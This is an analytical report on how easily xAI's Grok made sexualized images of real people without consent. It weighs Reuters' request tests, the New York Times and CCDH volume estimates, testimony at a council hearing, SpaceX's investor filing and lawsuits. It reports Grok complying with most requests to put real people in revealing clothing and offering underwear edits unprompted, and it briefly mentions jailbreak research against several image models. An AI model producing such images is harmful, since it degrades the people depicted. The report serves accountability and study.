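Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. Chance is plausible, since a gap at least this wide would appear in roughly one in ten comparisons even if nothing had changed. But Reuters had first asked for comment five days before the second round, so the company also had time to change something. When Reuters asked, X and xAI did not say whether they had made changes, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

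The second round is more damaging for the company, despite the lower rate. The companies' lawyers in the Amsterdam case said that tighter limits applied on X and the website by January 20. In the second round, which began a week after that date, Grok still produced sexualized images in response to two out of three requests. The article does not say whether the reporters used the website, the app or the private chat on X. The lawyers did not list the app, so if the reporters used it, the lawyers' statement could still be accurate, with weaker limits on the app.

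Of the 45 successful requests in the first round, 31 included a warning that the person was particularly vulnerable, and 17 included a statement that the user wanted the picture in order to degrade the person. The article does not give the number of failed requests that included the same warnings, so the exact success rates are unknown. But only ten requests failed in that round. Even if all ten had included the warning about vulnerability, Grok would have complied with 31 of 41 such requests, or 76%. By the same reasoning, it complied with at least 17 of the 27 possible requests, or 63%, in which users said they wanted to degrade someone. Grok therefore complied with most requests of both kinds, though the warnings may have had some effect.

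Some of the failures may not have been refusals. Across the two rounds, 24 requests produced no sexualized image, but Reuters received only seven messages describing a request as inappropriate. At other times Grok gave no response, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. Substituting an invented person could be a deliberate safeguard, but a generic error could come from either a safeguard or an overloaded server. Grok's safeguards may therefore have stopped fewer than the 24% of requests that failed.

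The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Some requests asked Grok to go further with a picture it had just made, so they were not independent attempts, and the photographs showed at most nine people. The reporters also wrote their requests to find failures, so their result does not measure how often Grok sexualizes someone during an ordinary edit. The result is still direct evidence about SpaceXAI's claim of "strict controls", since those controls are meant to block such requests.

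### The company's explanation

Musk had explained Grok's failures differently. eWeek's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk Over Grok’s Sexualized AI Deepfakes* (2026) quotes him as saying that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" and that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes cause something unexpected, which the company would fix at once.

The reporters were not hacking Grok, since they openly stated what they wanted and added that the subject objected. The other half of Musk's claim, which covers only illegal images, is harder to test against these results. Reuters did not ask for nudity, and a sexualized picture without nudity may be lawful in many places, so Grok could have complied with all 74 requests without contradicting that claim.

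The company was still using a version of this explanation after the Council hearing. In a November statement to Newsweek, quoted in Silverman's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026), a spokesperson blamed people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The statement was mainly about images of children, and many of the users who sought those may have done this. The spokesperson also said that the company had tightened Grok's protections earlier in the year, and that Grok is meant to refuse all requests for "explicit images of minors or real people".

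The word "explicit" matters in that sentence because a tool could refuse every explicit image of a real person and still turn a politician's portrait into an underwear picture. The spokesperson added that the company keeps testing and adjusting the protections. If so, it presumably has its own success rates, which are more recent and based on far more attempts than any newspaper could make. Publishing them, as OpenAI did for its image tool, would answer Menin better than offering to look into one incident.

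### Photographs of men and photographs of women

Two thirds of the Reuters reporters were men, and the article doesn't separate the results by sex. This matters because another test found a large difference between the sexes.

A reporter for The Verge uploaded several photographs of himself fully clothed, and Grok removed the clothing on request. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* says that this worked for free in the app, on the website and in the chatbot interface on X. The website did not require an account, according to techyes' *X grok ai deepfakes* (2026), which reproduces the reporter's summary. Grok also put him in bikinis but refused outright to do the same with photographs of women who had agreed to take part.

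The summary gives no number of attempts for the men or the women, so there is no success rate to compare with Reuters'. If Grok consistently refused requests for such images of women, the company had probably based a safeguard on the complaints it was receiving, which were mostly about women, and had not extended it to men.

Grok's compliance rate for requests about women could then be much lower than Reuters' overall rate of 76%, depending on how many requests involved women. If a third did, matching the share of women on the team, about 33 of the 98 requests used a woman's photograph. Only 24 requests failed in total, so even if all 24 involved women, Grok would have complied with the other nine, or 27% of the requests about women. That is far below 76% but still much too high for a strict control. The one-third share is a guess, though, and Reuters could replace it with the real figure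 from its notes.

WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* quotes another tester, a researcher who uploaded an image of a person who appeared to be a woman to Grok Imagine and got back an image of her in swimwear. The magazine's own reporters used free accounts on Grok's website in Britain and the United States to remove the clothing from two images of men, with no apparent restrictions. The British version of the app prompted the user for a year of birth before it undressed a man. This helps keep children away from adult material if users enter their true birth year, but it doesn't establish whether the man in the photograph agreed.

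These results are too few to show whether Grok protected women better than men in January. The Verge's reporter and the researcher in WIRED may have used different modes, and a safeguard that blocks most requests will still let some through. The 76% rate may be too high an estimate for a portrait of a woman such as Menin, even for the month when Reuters measured it.

The tests' results also seem to differ on nudity. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes Grok as typically refusing to make nude images but agreeing to put the subjects of photographs in revealing clothes. AI Forensics found nudity on Grok's website, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because those images may have shown invented people. The group's lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, doesn't specify in the remarks that WIRED quotes. Grok's maker may intend it to draw nude invented adults. Common Sense Media's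 *Grok and @grok on X* also found few restrictions on adult content when Grok's Kids Mode was off, but that finding concerns what young users can reach and can't be compared with a test on uploaded portraits.

### What other companies' tools did

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about nonconsensual content. Meta told Reuters its tools would not comply with requests for nonconsensual intimate images, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and was monitoring use. Alphabet did not reply.

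This is the best evidence that Grok's behavior was a choice, or at least a neglected problem, rather than a limit of the technology. The article does not give the number of requests each rival received, but it would have to be very small to explain the result. If a rival had no successes in 20 attempts, its exact 95% interval would reach up to 17%, still well below the bottom of either interval for Grok.

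The Reuters test doesn't establish, however, what ChatGPT or Gemini would have done with Menin's headshot. The reporters had told the tools that the person did not consent, and the refusals that the article quotes from ChatGPT and Llama both refer to consent or harm. A system can learn to react to such a statement without being able to protect someone whose photograph is submitted without one. As far as anyone has described it, the request involving Menin included no such statement.

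Grok's rivals did less well in later comparisons. In June, IBTimes UK summarized an investigation in which WIRED gave other chatbots two requests that Grok had received. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude refused both, while Gemini fulfilled one. This shows that Gemini's safeguards were imperfect, but two requests are too few to rank the companies. Claude's refusals should count for little, because it has no feature for making or editing images.

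Security researchers who set out to defeat the safeguards have had more success against the same companies. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had got forbidden pictures from Grok, and earlier from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's pictures looked more realistic. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the method. In October, two days before SpaceXAI testified, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) summarized research in which an attack got nude images fairly consistently from OpenAI's and Google's newer image models.

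The results of these attacks can't be compared with the Reuters percentages. Researchers who spend days looking for a weakness measure how much effort a safeguard can withstand, while Reuters measured what happened when people simply asked. In the published results, OpenAI and Google handled simple requests far better than xAI did in January, but were vulnerable to skilled attackers in the autumn. Most people who want to humiliate a classmate or colleague are not skilled attackers, so a safeguard that stops simple requests would still prevent a lot of harm.

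In a lawsuit, Virginia's attorney general makes the stronger claim that most major developers designed their products so that people could not use them to make sexualized images, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The June and October findings contradict this claim if it means that the products cannot make such images at all. OPB also notes that the Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on news outlets' investigative reporting. A complaint that repeats a newspaper's test adds the state's legal argument but does not count as a second test.

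Academic benchmarks could remove much of this uncertainty because they give many models the same requests and score the results in the same way. *UniSAFE* (2026) covers image editing and includes multi-step conversations in which an ordinary scene gradually becomes sexual. These are closer to Menin's reported follow-up prompts than any single request is. But in the sexual example of this kind, the model invents the woman at an early step, so the example tests whether a model will gradually produce nudity, not whether it will refuse to sexualize a photograph of a real person. A benchmark suited to Menin's question would start from portraits of consenting adults, include requests with and without a statement about consent, and count underwear and sexual poses separately from nudity.

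### The test nearest to the hearing

The Guardian published a small test, mainly about religious dress, on October 1, fifteen days before Menin questioned the company. After a French member of parliament posted an altered picture of a real Muslim woman without her hijab, the newspaper tested which chatbots would make a similar change. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from a picture of a woman when asked. Gemini at first refused, saying that it could not alter someone's appearance without consent, but did so when the reporter reworded the request. Claude said it would not make such a change.

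The reporter later asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, and both declined. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that Grok then offered a "less explicit version", with options including underwear and a partial reveal. The companies declined to comment.

In this part of the test, Grok refused a request to undress a woman but offered underwear without being asked. The refusal counts as a pass on a narrow scoring, but the offer is some evidence that Grok would sexualize her. It is weaker evidence than a finished picture, because a check on the finished image might have blocked the result, and SmarterArticles does not say that the reporter accepted the offer.

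The woman was also not real; Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) calls the pictures simulated portraits. SpaceXAI's written ban covers real people, so the company could argue that Grok was allowed to offer more because no one could be hurt. This defense works only if Grok had identified the portrait as artificial, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had. Gemini's first refusal mentioned photographs of real people, so at least one of the tools seems to have treated her as real or possibly real.

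Menin's account fits this result fairly well. The Guardian's test makes it more plausible that the options EFE mentions were proposals for sexual changes and not general editing suggestions, because Grok had offered a reporter something similar about two weeks earlier. However, the Guardian's reporter got a milder suggestion after a refusal, while Menin described suggestions that went further than the picture she already had. Both would make sense if Grok blocks nudity but allows most sexualized changes short of it. A nude picture of Menin would have been harder to reconcile with Grok's refusal to remove a dress, but no account says that hers was nude.

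The January results also fit her account, but they are weaker evidence because they are older. At the rate Reuters found in its second round, a user would get a sexualized image on the first request about two times in three, so Menin would not have needed luck or special skill. But SpaceXAI released a new image editor on August 7 and a broader written ban a week later, and none of these tests used a photograph of a real person after those changes. The rate for a woman's portrait in October could have been 67% or a small fraction of that. The Guardian's test can't narrow this down because it consisted of a few requests about an invented woman. Axios' experience in July also showed that two people can try the same thing on Grok within days of each other and get different answers.

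## Estimates of how many sexualized images Grok made

In the weeks before a few testers tried to catch Grok failing, many more X users were asking it for similar pictures. Outsiders could count the results because the Grok account posts its edits as public replies. Two estimates appeared on January 22, 2026. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, put the total at about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

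### How The New York Times made its estimate

Conger and colleagues first counted all the images Grok posted, sexualized or not. Using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, they found more than 4.4 million between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They trace the surge to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

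The reporters then ran 525,000 of the images, all posted from January 1 to 7, through two AI models. One identified images of women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. Links in the article suggest that these were Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in a picture, and OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. The reporters checked a selection of posts by eye and concluded that at least 41% of posts most likely contained sexualized imagery of women. 41% of 4.4 million images is about 1.8 million.

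If the 525,000 images were a random selection, sampling error would change the total by only about 6,000. But the article does not explain how the reporters selected the images, how many they checked by eye or how often the models were wrong. The calculation also assumes that the share on December 31 and January 8, which the sample did not cover, was the same as on the other days. The reporters call their figure conservative, so they probably left out doubtful cases.

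### How the Center made its estimate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate studied the period from December 29 to January 8, when Grok produced 4.6 million images on X. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 and used an AI tool to find the sexualized ones. They excluded cartoons and counted photorealistic images that showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

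The Center gives the tool an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualized and the share of sexualized images that the tool flagged. An AI-assisted process found possible sexualized images of children, and researchers then reviewed them to confirm that the person was clearly under 18.

### From 20,000 images to 3 million

The tool flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 images, or about 65%. The Center's published totals imply that it multiplied this share by about 4,621,000 images to get its estimate of 3.0 million. Each image in the sample therefore represented about 231 images on X.

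Another random sample would have given a slightly different share. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the sample size. Here it is √(0.65 × 0.35/20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, which is 0.66 points, or about 31,000 images scaled up. Counting only sampling error, the 95% interval for the total is 2.97 to 3.03 million images.

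The tool's errors and the definition of a sexualized image matter much more than sampling error. An F1 score of 95% doesn't show whether the tool's errors were mostly false alarms, mostly missed images or a balance of the two that cancels out. If a stricter researcher excluded a tenth of the flagged images because they showed people in ordinary swimwear, the total would fall by 300,000, about ten times the sampling error.

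Counting only women would lower the estimate further. *Grok Unleashed*, an AI Forensics report (Bouchaud, 2026), analyzed 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1 and found that 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. The last row of the table below applies that share to the Center's total.

| What changes | Resulting total | Difference from 3.00 million |
|---|---|---|
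| A different random sample (95% interval) | 2.97 to 3.03 million | up to 31,000 either way |
| All the tool's errors were false alarms | 2.72 million | −290,000 |
| All the tool's errors were missed images | 3.32 million | +320,000 |
| The definition excludes a tenth of the flagged images | 2.70 million | −300,000 |
| Only images of women count | 2.43 million | −570,000 |

A larger sample would reduce only the error in the first row. If the Center had sampled 80,000 images, the sampling error would have halved to about 15,000, but the decision about ordinary swimwear would still have changed the total by 300,000.

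The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on 101 images. The 95% interval for a count of 101 is about 82 to 123, which scales up to between 19,000 and 28,000 images. Bouchaud found a much lower share, with a manual check of images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger identifying 30 in minimal attire, also out of 20,000. That would be about 7,000 images when scaled to the Center's total. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the samples covered different dates, the Center's definition was broader, and both groups had to judge age from appearance. Grok almost certainly published thousands of sexualized images of apparent children in those weeks, and may well have published more than 20,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of apparent children in the Center's sample were still accessible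 on X on January 15.

### Why the two totals differ by 1.2 million

The Center's longer period explains little of the gap because the extra days, December 29 and 30, came before most of the surge. If 65% of the newspaper's 4.4 million images were sexualized, which is the Center's share, the total would be 2.86 million, close to the Center's 3 million. If 81% of those images showed women, which is Bouchaud's share, the total for women would be about 2.3 million. This last figure is rough because Bouchaud's share describes people in minimal attire, while the Center also counted people sexualized in other ways.

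The remaining difference of about half a million images is most likely due to the newspaper's stricter definition of what is sexual. The Center's definition includes any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear. The newspaper used a model to classify images as sexual, and such a model might not flag an ordinary beach picture. The two estimates are therefore compatible. They mostly cover the same images, so adding them would count many images twice.

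### Real people and consent

Neither estimate measures how many real people Grok sexualized without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not distinguish edited photographs from photorealistic images of people Grok had invented from a written description. It also could not tell whether a photograph was already sexualized before Grok changed it, or whether the subject had agreed. If someone asked for a realistic picture of himself in a bikini as a joke, as Musk may have done, that picture would count toward the 3 million.

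Other evidence makes it likely that many subjects were real people who had not consented. Conger and colleagues found altered images of influencers, musicians and actresses, and of women who appeared to be ordinary users. They quote one woman who told Grok to delete a sexualized image of her because she had not given permission. In Bouchaud's data, 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok came from someone other than the original poster. That would be strong evidence about consent if all these replies were requests for images, but the report estimates only that at least a quarter of mentions asked for one. People might also have been asking Grok to edit pictures of a celebrity or a cartoon character that someone else had posted.

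Only 6% of Bouchaud's images showed a public figure whom the classifying model recognized. The report infers that most of the others were probably regular users or minor influencers. This is plausible because people mainly used Grok in replies, but an unrecognized face could also belong to an invented woman.

The estimates also count images rather than people. A user who made ten changes to one woman's photograph could add ten images to the total, so the number of people affected was probably well below 3 million.

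Both totals cover only X and leave out everything that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, so they are too low for Grok as a whole by an unknown amount. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and reports that the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. If users had chosen to share these conversations, the sample may not be typical of private use, so it can't supply the missing number. If Menin made her picture in the app, a count like these would have missed it.

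### What volume adds to the question of ease

Ordinary users could easily make such images in those weeks. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, an average of between two and three each, so they were not the work of a few experts. AI Forensics adds that simple, direct requests worked, so users did not need to get around any protection. Musk's explanation that "adversarial hacking" caused unexpected results does not fit the evidence for this period.

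Grok also produced far more of these images than websites dedicated to undressing people. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a count by Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes. Oh found that over 24 hours on January 5 and 6, the Grok account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the other top five websites averaged 79. Tools for making these images already existed, but Grok put one inside a large social network that already had the photographs and an audience.

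Oh's figures are hard to reconcile with the larger estimates. According to TechSpot, Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, compared with the Center's 65%. If the 85% applied to the same day, 6,700 sexualized images an hour would mean about 7,900 images an hour in total. Tweet Binder's data give an average of about 20,000 an hour over the nine days. Oh may have captured only part of the output, or the 85% may come from a different collection. The share depended heavily on which images researchers collected and how they classified them.

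None of these counts shows how often requests for sexualized images succeeded, because they include only images that Grok finished and posted. Users could have obtained 3 million sexualized images from 3.3 million requests, a success rate of about 90%, or from 30 million requests, a rate of 10%. The Center's 65% is a share of finished images, and it would have been lower if Grok had also made more non-sexualized images. A researcher could estimate the success rate by collecting a random sample of public requests and checking whether Grok posted an image, refused, or didn't reply. X could do this more reliably from its own records, since users delete posts.

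These figures also describe Grok before X's main restrictions and the August editor, so they can't show how easily Menin or anyone else could have made such a picture in October.

### The months after the restrictions

No regulator, researcher or company appears to have published a count of Grok's sexualized images for the months after X restricted the tool. The closest available measurement is from AI Forensics, which found a mid-January drop in the share of revealing images on X, but it covers only two days and gives no total. The number of images was also falling, because the paywall shut out most of the people who had been making them. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

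The later fall in revealing pictures may partly reflect a change in the clothing Grok depicted. After X announced its ban on revealing clothing, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A one-piece bathing suit counts as sexualized under the Center's definition, but a researcher looking for "minimal attire" might leave it out. A repeat count would need to apply the January definition to both periods, because otherwise any difference could come mostly from the change in definition.

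Later reports show that the images continued but do not measure how many there were. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found dozens of sexualized deepfakes of women, according to AI Directory. These figures do not give a reliable estimate of the sexualized share of Grok's output, because people had made those links public and WIRED was looking for abuse. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits were effective. The commissioner was judging the company's evidence, so the limits could still have been working.

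Two other figures from the summer give only indirect evidence of scale. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) reported that adult uses accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Adult use can include pictures of invented people, so this isn't a count of sexualized images of real ones. Begeek's *Grok* (2026) covers a tally by Resemble AI, which linked Grok to 87% of the AI-generated files in the deepfake attacks it had identified in 2026. Only 137 of the 821 attacks were sexual, and the January surge alone could account for much of the 87%.

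Without newer numbers, people still cite the old ones. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a June study of AI-made sexual images on the message board 4chan, repeats the 3 million estimate. Virginia's November complaint does too, according to AiSeek's *Virginia suit cites more than 20,000 images of children* (2026).

Outsiders have had trouble getting the data for a new count. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies automated systems, into nonconsensual sexual images on the network. Musk also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Center published its Grok estimate. Even researchers with full access to X would miss the private images from the app and website, which only the company can count.

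## Testimony, company filings and court complaints

Outsiders can test Grok and count the pictures it produces, but they can only guess why its controls let those pictures through. A former engineer and a company manager have testified about this, and SpaceX has described Grok's permissive modes to investors. People who found altered pictures of themselves have gone to court, as have several governments. Nearly all these sources have a stake in the outcome, and they face very different penalties for getting the facts wrong.

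### The former engineer

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led research tooling for Grok, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). Of the witnesses who spoke about Grok at the October 16 hearing, only Kim is known to have helped build it. He told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he worked there, BKReader reports.

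That is 1.5% of the technical staff. Those three people presumably had to cover every kind of danger, from weapons instructions to sexual images, which could help explain why Grok so often failed to refuse. But the figure may leave out the people who built filters for requests and finished images, since that work is not necessarily "training". The figure is also old, because Kim left in September 2025, about three months before users flooded X with edited pictures and 13 months before the hearing. SpaceXAI could have hired many more safety staff since then. Castillo Madrid could have answered Kim by giving the current number, but no published account includes one.

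Kim's other remark is closer to Menin's complaint. According to an EFE report carried by Calibre800, he told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable (the phrase is translated from EFE's Spanish). Kim still worked at xAI when it introduced its "spicy" mode in the summer of 2025, so he was in a position to know what the company had decided to allow. EFE does not report whether he meant nudes of real people. The rule Musk stated in January allowed some nudity, but only for imaginary adults, and a company following that rule could also have called tasteful nudes acceptable. The remark is evidence that xAI deliberately allowed nudity, but not that it meant to allow nude pictures of anyone whose photograph a user uploaded.

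Kim has two reasons to describe the company as careless. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June in Santa Clara County, California, and he is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026). The lawsuit seeks compensatory and punitive damages. Kim claims he complained repeatedly to his supervisors and lost his job before a planned safety presentation to company leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

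Coverage of his lawsuit describes warnings about discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. His testimony had a similar emphasis. Kang reports that he talked about bombs and biological weapons. Sexualized images seem to have been a minor part of his dispute with xAI, so he may know less about the image tool than about the chatbot. He also has less to gain in court from exaggerating his claims about nudes.

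Kim's complaint blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, rather than Musk. It alleges that Ba ignored Musk's direction to obey the law and set up safety processes, tried to avoid safety testing that the European Union required for a coding model, and would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse. Kang adds that Kim testified that his boss dismissed safety work as useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. If Kim is right, Grok's safeguards could have been weak because managers cared more about performance, without anyone deciding that it should sexualize real people.

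These claims are untested and depend partly on private conversations that Ba may remember differently. Neither company had commented when eWeek reported the suit. Even if Kim wins, the court will have decided why xAI dismissed him, not whether its image controls worked.

### The manager who testified under oath

Castillo Madrid could face prosecution for perjury if she knowingly lied to the Council, so her testimony should carry more weight than a press statement. But the difference is small for a claim as general as "strict controls". A government relations manager could honestly repeat what engineers had told her, and if the claim was false, it would be hard to prove that she knew.

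Her testimony about Kim was more specific, but reports of it differ. BKReader reports that she said under oath that she was unaware of his termination and of the allegations he had raised. Kang quotes her as saying she did "not know about that incident", while EFE reports that she avoided commenting on the dismissal. A person can know that a colleague has sued without knowing first-hand how he lost his job.

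If Castillo Madrid meant that she had never heard of the case, that is surprising, because news organizations had covered the lawsuit four months earlier and Kim was testifying at the same hearing. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Kang does not report any evidence from Menin about what Castillo Madrid knew, and the coverage does not mention a perjury charge.

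If Castillo Madrid did not know about a publicized complaint over Grok's safety, nobody had briefed her well on the subject of the hearing, and her assurance about strict controls is less credible. If she did know, she was not candid. She may have wanted to avoid discussing a case still in court, but she could have told the Council so.

SpaceXAI also had a financial reason to keep its answers general. By October it was defending several lawsuits over Grok's images, and plaintiffs could have quoted any detailed admission that a safeguard had failed.

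### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX had to describe the main risks of its business in a filing before it sold shares to the public in June. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in such a filing, so a company has good reason to be accurate. It also has reason to list every risk it can think of, because shareholders find it harder to complain later about a risk it disclosed.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* says SpaceX disclosed in its filing that Grok generated sexualized and nonconsensual explicit images, particularly in its "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have reduced safety filters. It also says SpaceX reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses.

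An AI system wrote this summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organization's official view. It should not be read as SpaceX's own wording either. According to a second passage on the same page, the filing states that the modes "have caused or could cause" harm, which is a much weaker admission than the one in the first passage. Companies usually describe risks in such conditional terms.

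The description of the modes is the most useful part of the filing, because SpaceX had no reason to tell investors that it offered reduced filters if it did not. Sexual content is therefore partly a product feature, which fits Kim's remark about nudes and makes it harder to blame only users who break the rules. But a company can offer adult content and still intend to block sexualized pictures of real people, so the filing does not settle whether SpaceX expected what happened to Menin. The filing does mean that the company's leaders knew of the danger at least four months before the hearing.

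Under American accounting rules, a company generally records a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. If "reserved" is the right word for the $500 million, SpaceX expected to pay something, though companies often settle claims they believe they could defeat. The summary links the money to Grok's images, but a sum that large could also cover unrelated disputes.

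### People who found pictures of themselves

A person in an altered picture knows which photograph was used and whether they agreed to the change, but may not know what the user asked for or how often Grok refused. The table lists what six people allege. Its sources are BKReader for Jess Asato, *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* (Nolan, 2026) for Ashley St. Clair, and KQED for the four people suing under pseudonyms in San José.

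| Person | Original photograph | What Grok allegedly made |
|---|---|---|
| Jess Asato, British MP | Not identified | Explicit images and videos |
| Ashley St. Clair, influencer | Pictures from her X profile | Sexualized images, including some that she says depicted her as a minor |
| South Carolina woman | Fully clothed photo, posted January 2 | An image that Grok posted publicly, which she found the next day |
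| "Ohio Doe" | Photo posted January 1 | At least six altered images within two days |
| "New Jersey Doe" | Shirtless photo of himself, posted January 4 | Two altered images, which he found the next day |
| "South Carolina Roe" | Images of her as a minor | Sexualized images that she says her father made and that did not appear on X |

The South Carolina woman's case is the most like Menin's, since she too says that Grok started from an ordinary clothed photograph. If her account is accurate, a stranger needed only a picture she had posted the day before. St. Clair's account also suggests that Grok edited a real photograph. She told Nolan that her toddler's backpack was visible in the background of one picture, a detail Grok would have been unlikely to invent from a written description.

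Courts can check most of these claims more easily than the Council can check Menin's. Grok's public replies on X should have left a record of the original photograph, the request, the account that made it and the result. The three San José plaintiffs who use X also reported the images to the company at the time. "South Carolina Roe" may have to rely on evidence from the investigation of her father, whom police arrested on charges of possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material.

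The plaintiffs' evidence mostly concerns early January. The three X users say that Grok altered their pictures in the first five days of the month, before X restricted the tool. St. Clair's account extends to late January, when she said that people could still use Grok's app and website to make such images of her after X had announced its limits.

St. Clair has a personal conflict with Musk, with whom she has a child. After she expressed regret about her earlier views on transgender rights, he threatened in a since-deleted post to sue for full custody. Her account of the company's motives therefore calls for caution, but the conflict has little bearing on whether the pictures exist. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. Before ruling, the court would probably have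 to examine what safeguards Grok already has, which the published accounts of the Council hearing do not establish.

In its reported answers to St. Clair and the San José plaintiffs, the company argues mainly about where and when courts should hear the cases. X's terms require users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, and the company countersued St. Clair, alleging that she broke those terms. She replies that her claim is about images other people made of her, not about her own use of X.

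In San José, xAI argues that the three X users accepted the terms by twice clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. The users' lawyers respond that xAI has produced no screenshots of the screens and has not said which plaintiff saw which one. They add that "New Jersey Doe" opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes. xAI's position has some support, since three judges in the same district have enforced the Texas clause. The clause would be harder to apply to "South Carolina Roe", who is not alleged to use X.

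The company has also asked the San José judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, probably those against Roe's father. In these arguments, the company neither disputes nor concedes that Grok made the pictures, because defendants usually argue about the proper court before they answer the allegations.

### Baltimore's complaint

Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX on March 24 under its consumer protection ordinance. The city argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that the companies deceived residents by publishing rules against nonconsensual sexual images while Grok was producing them. It also argues that the product is unfair because people cannot avoid being harmed by a tool that strangers use on their photographs. The city wants the court to order the companies to stop, pay penalties and restitution, and surrender profits.

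The city alleges that Grok sexualizes people "with minimal prompting" and attributes this to "design choices embedded in its model rather than detailed user instruction". One of its examples is an August 2025 test in which a reporter for The Verge got topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift from Grok Imagine without asking for nudity. In such a case, the user only has to choose a permissive setting. But Mashable found in the same month that Grok Imagine stopped short of nudity, so its output varied between users.

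The complaint also states that Grok can produce up to four images from a text prompt in about three to five seconds. That speed makes Menin's account of the timing believable, and the several images EFE mentions could have come from one request. It also makes "within seconds" less informative, since a user could try several times in a minute or two.

Baltimore accuses the companies of using the January paywall on X to make money from the scandal. The city has yet to prove that profit was the motive, and charging users also cut the number of people making images.

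The complaint is weaker in several places where it claims to quote the companies. It describes early January posts about "lapses in safeguards" as admissions by the defendants, but the posts came from the Grok account, where the chatbot writes the replies, so they are poor evidence of what its makers knew. One of the posts ends with a count of its own characters, which suggests that software wrote it and no employee edited it.

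Baltimore also quotes marketing that promised that spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people". The footnote cites a page on grok-imagine.art, not xAI's own site. The promise would be very damaging to the companies, but Baltimore would have to show that they ran or approved the page, and they may not have. The city has stronger evidence in xAI's own policy, which already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

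Baltimore's lawyers also overstate some of the research they cite. For example, they describe The New York Times' estimate of sexualized images of women as a count of real people that included men and children. They acknowledge that by mid-January journalists and users were reporting that Grok still made such images in response to "more sophisticated user prompts", which does not fit easily with "minimal prompting". This suggests that the new limits were stopping at least some simple requests, although Reuters still had a high success rate with plain ones later that month.

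The complaint compares xAI with its competitors by citing SpeechMap.AI, which rated Grok the most permissive language model it had tested, and the nonprofit SaferAI, which ranked xAI last among its peers for the maturity of its risk management. SaferAI's ranking is consistent with Kim's description of the company. As the complaint describes them, neither assessment measures how an image editor handles a photograph of a real person.

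### The states' complaints

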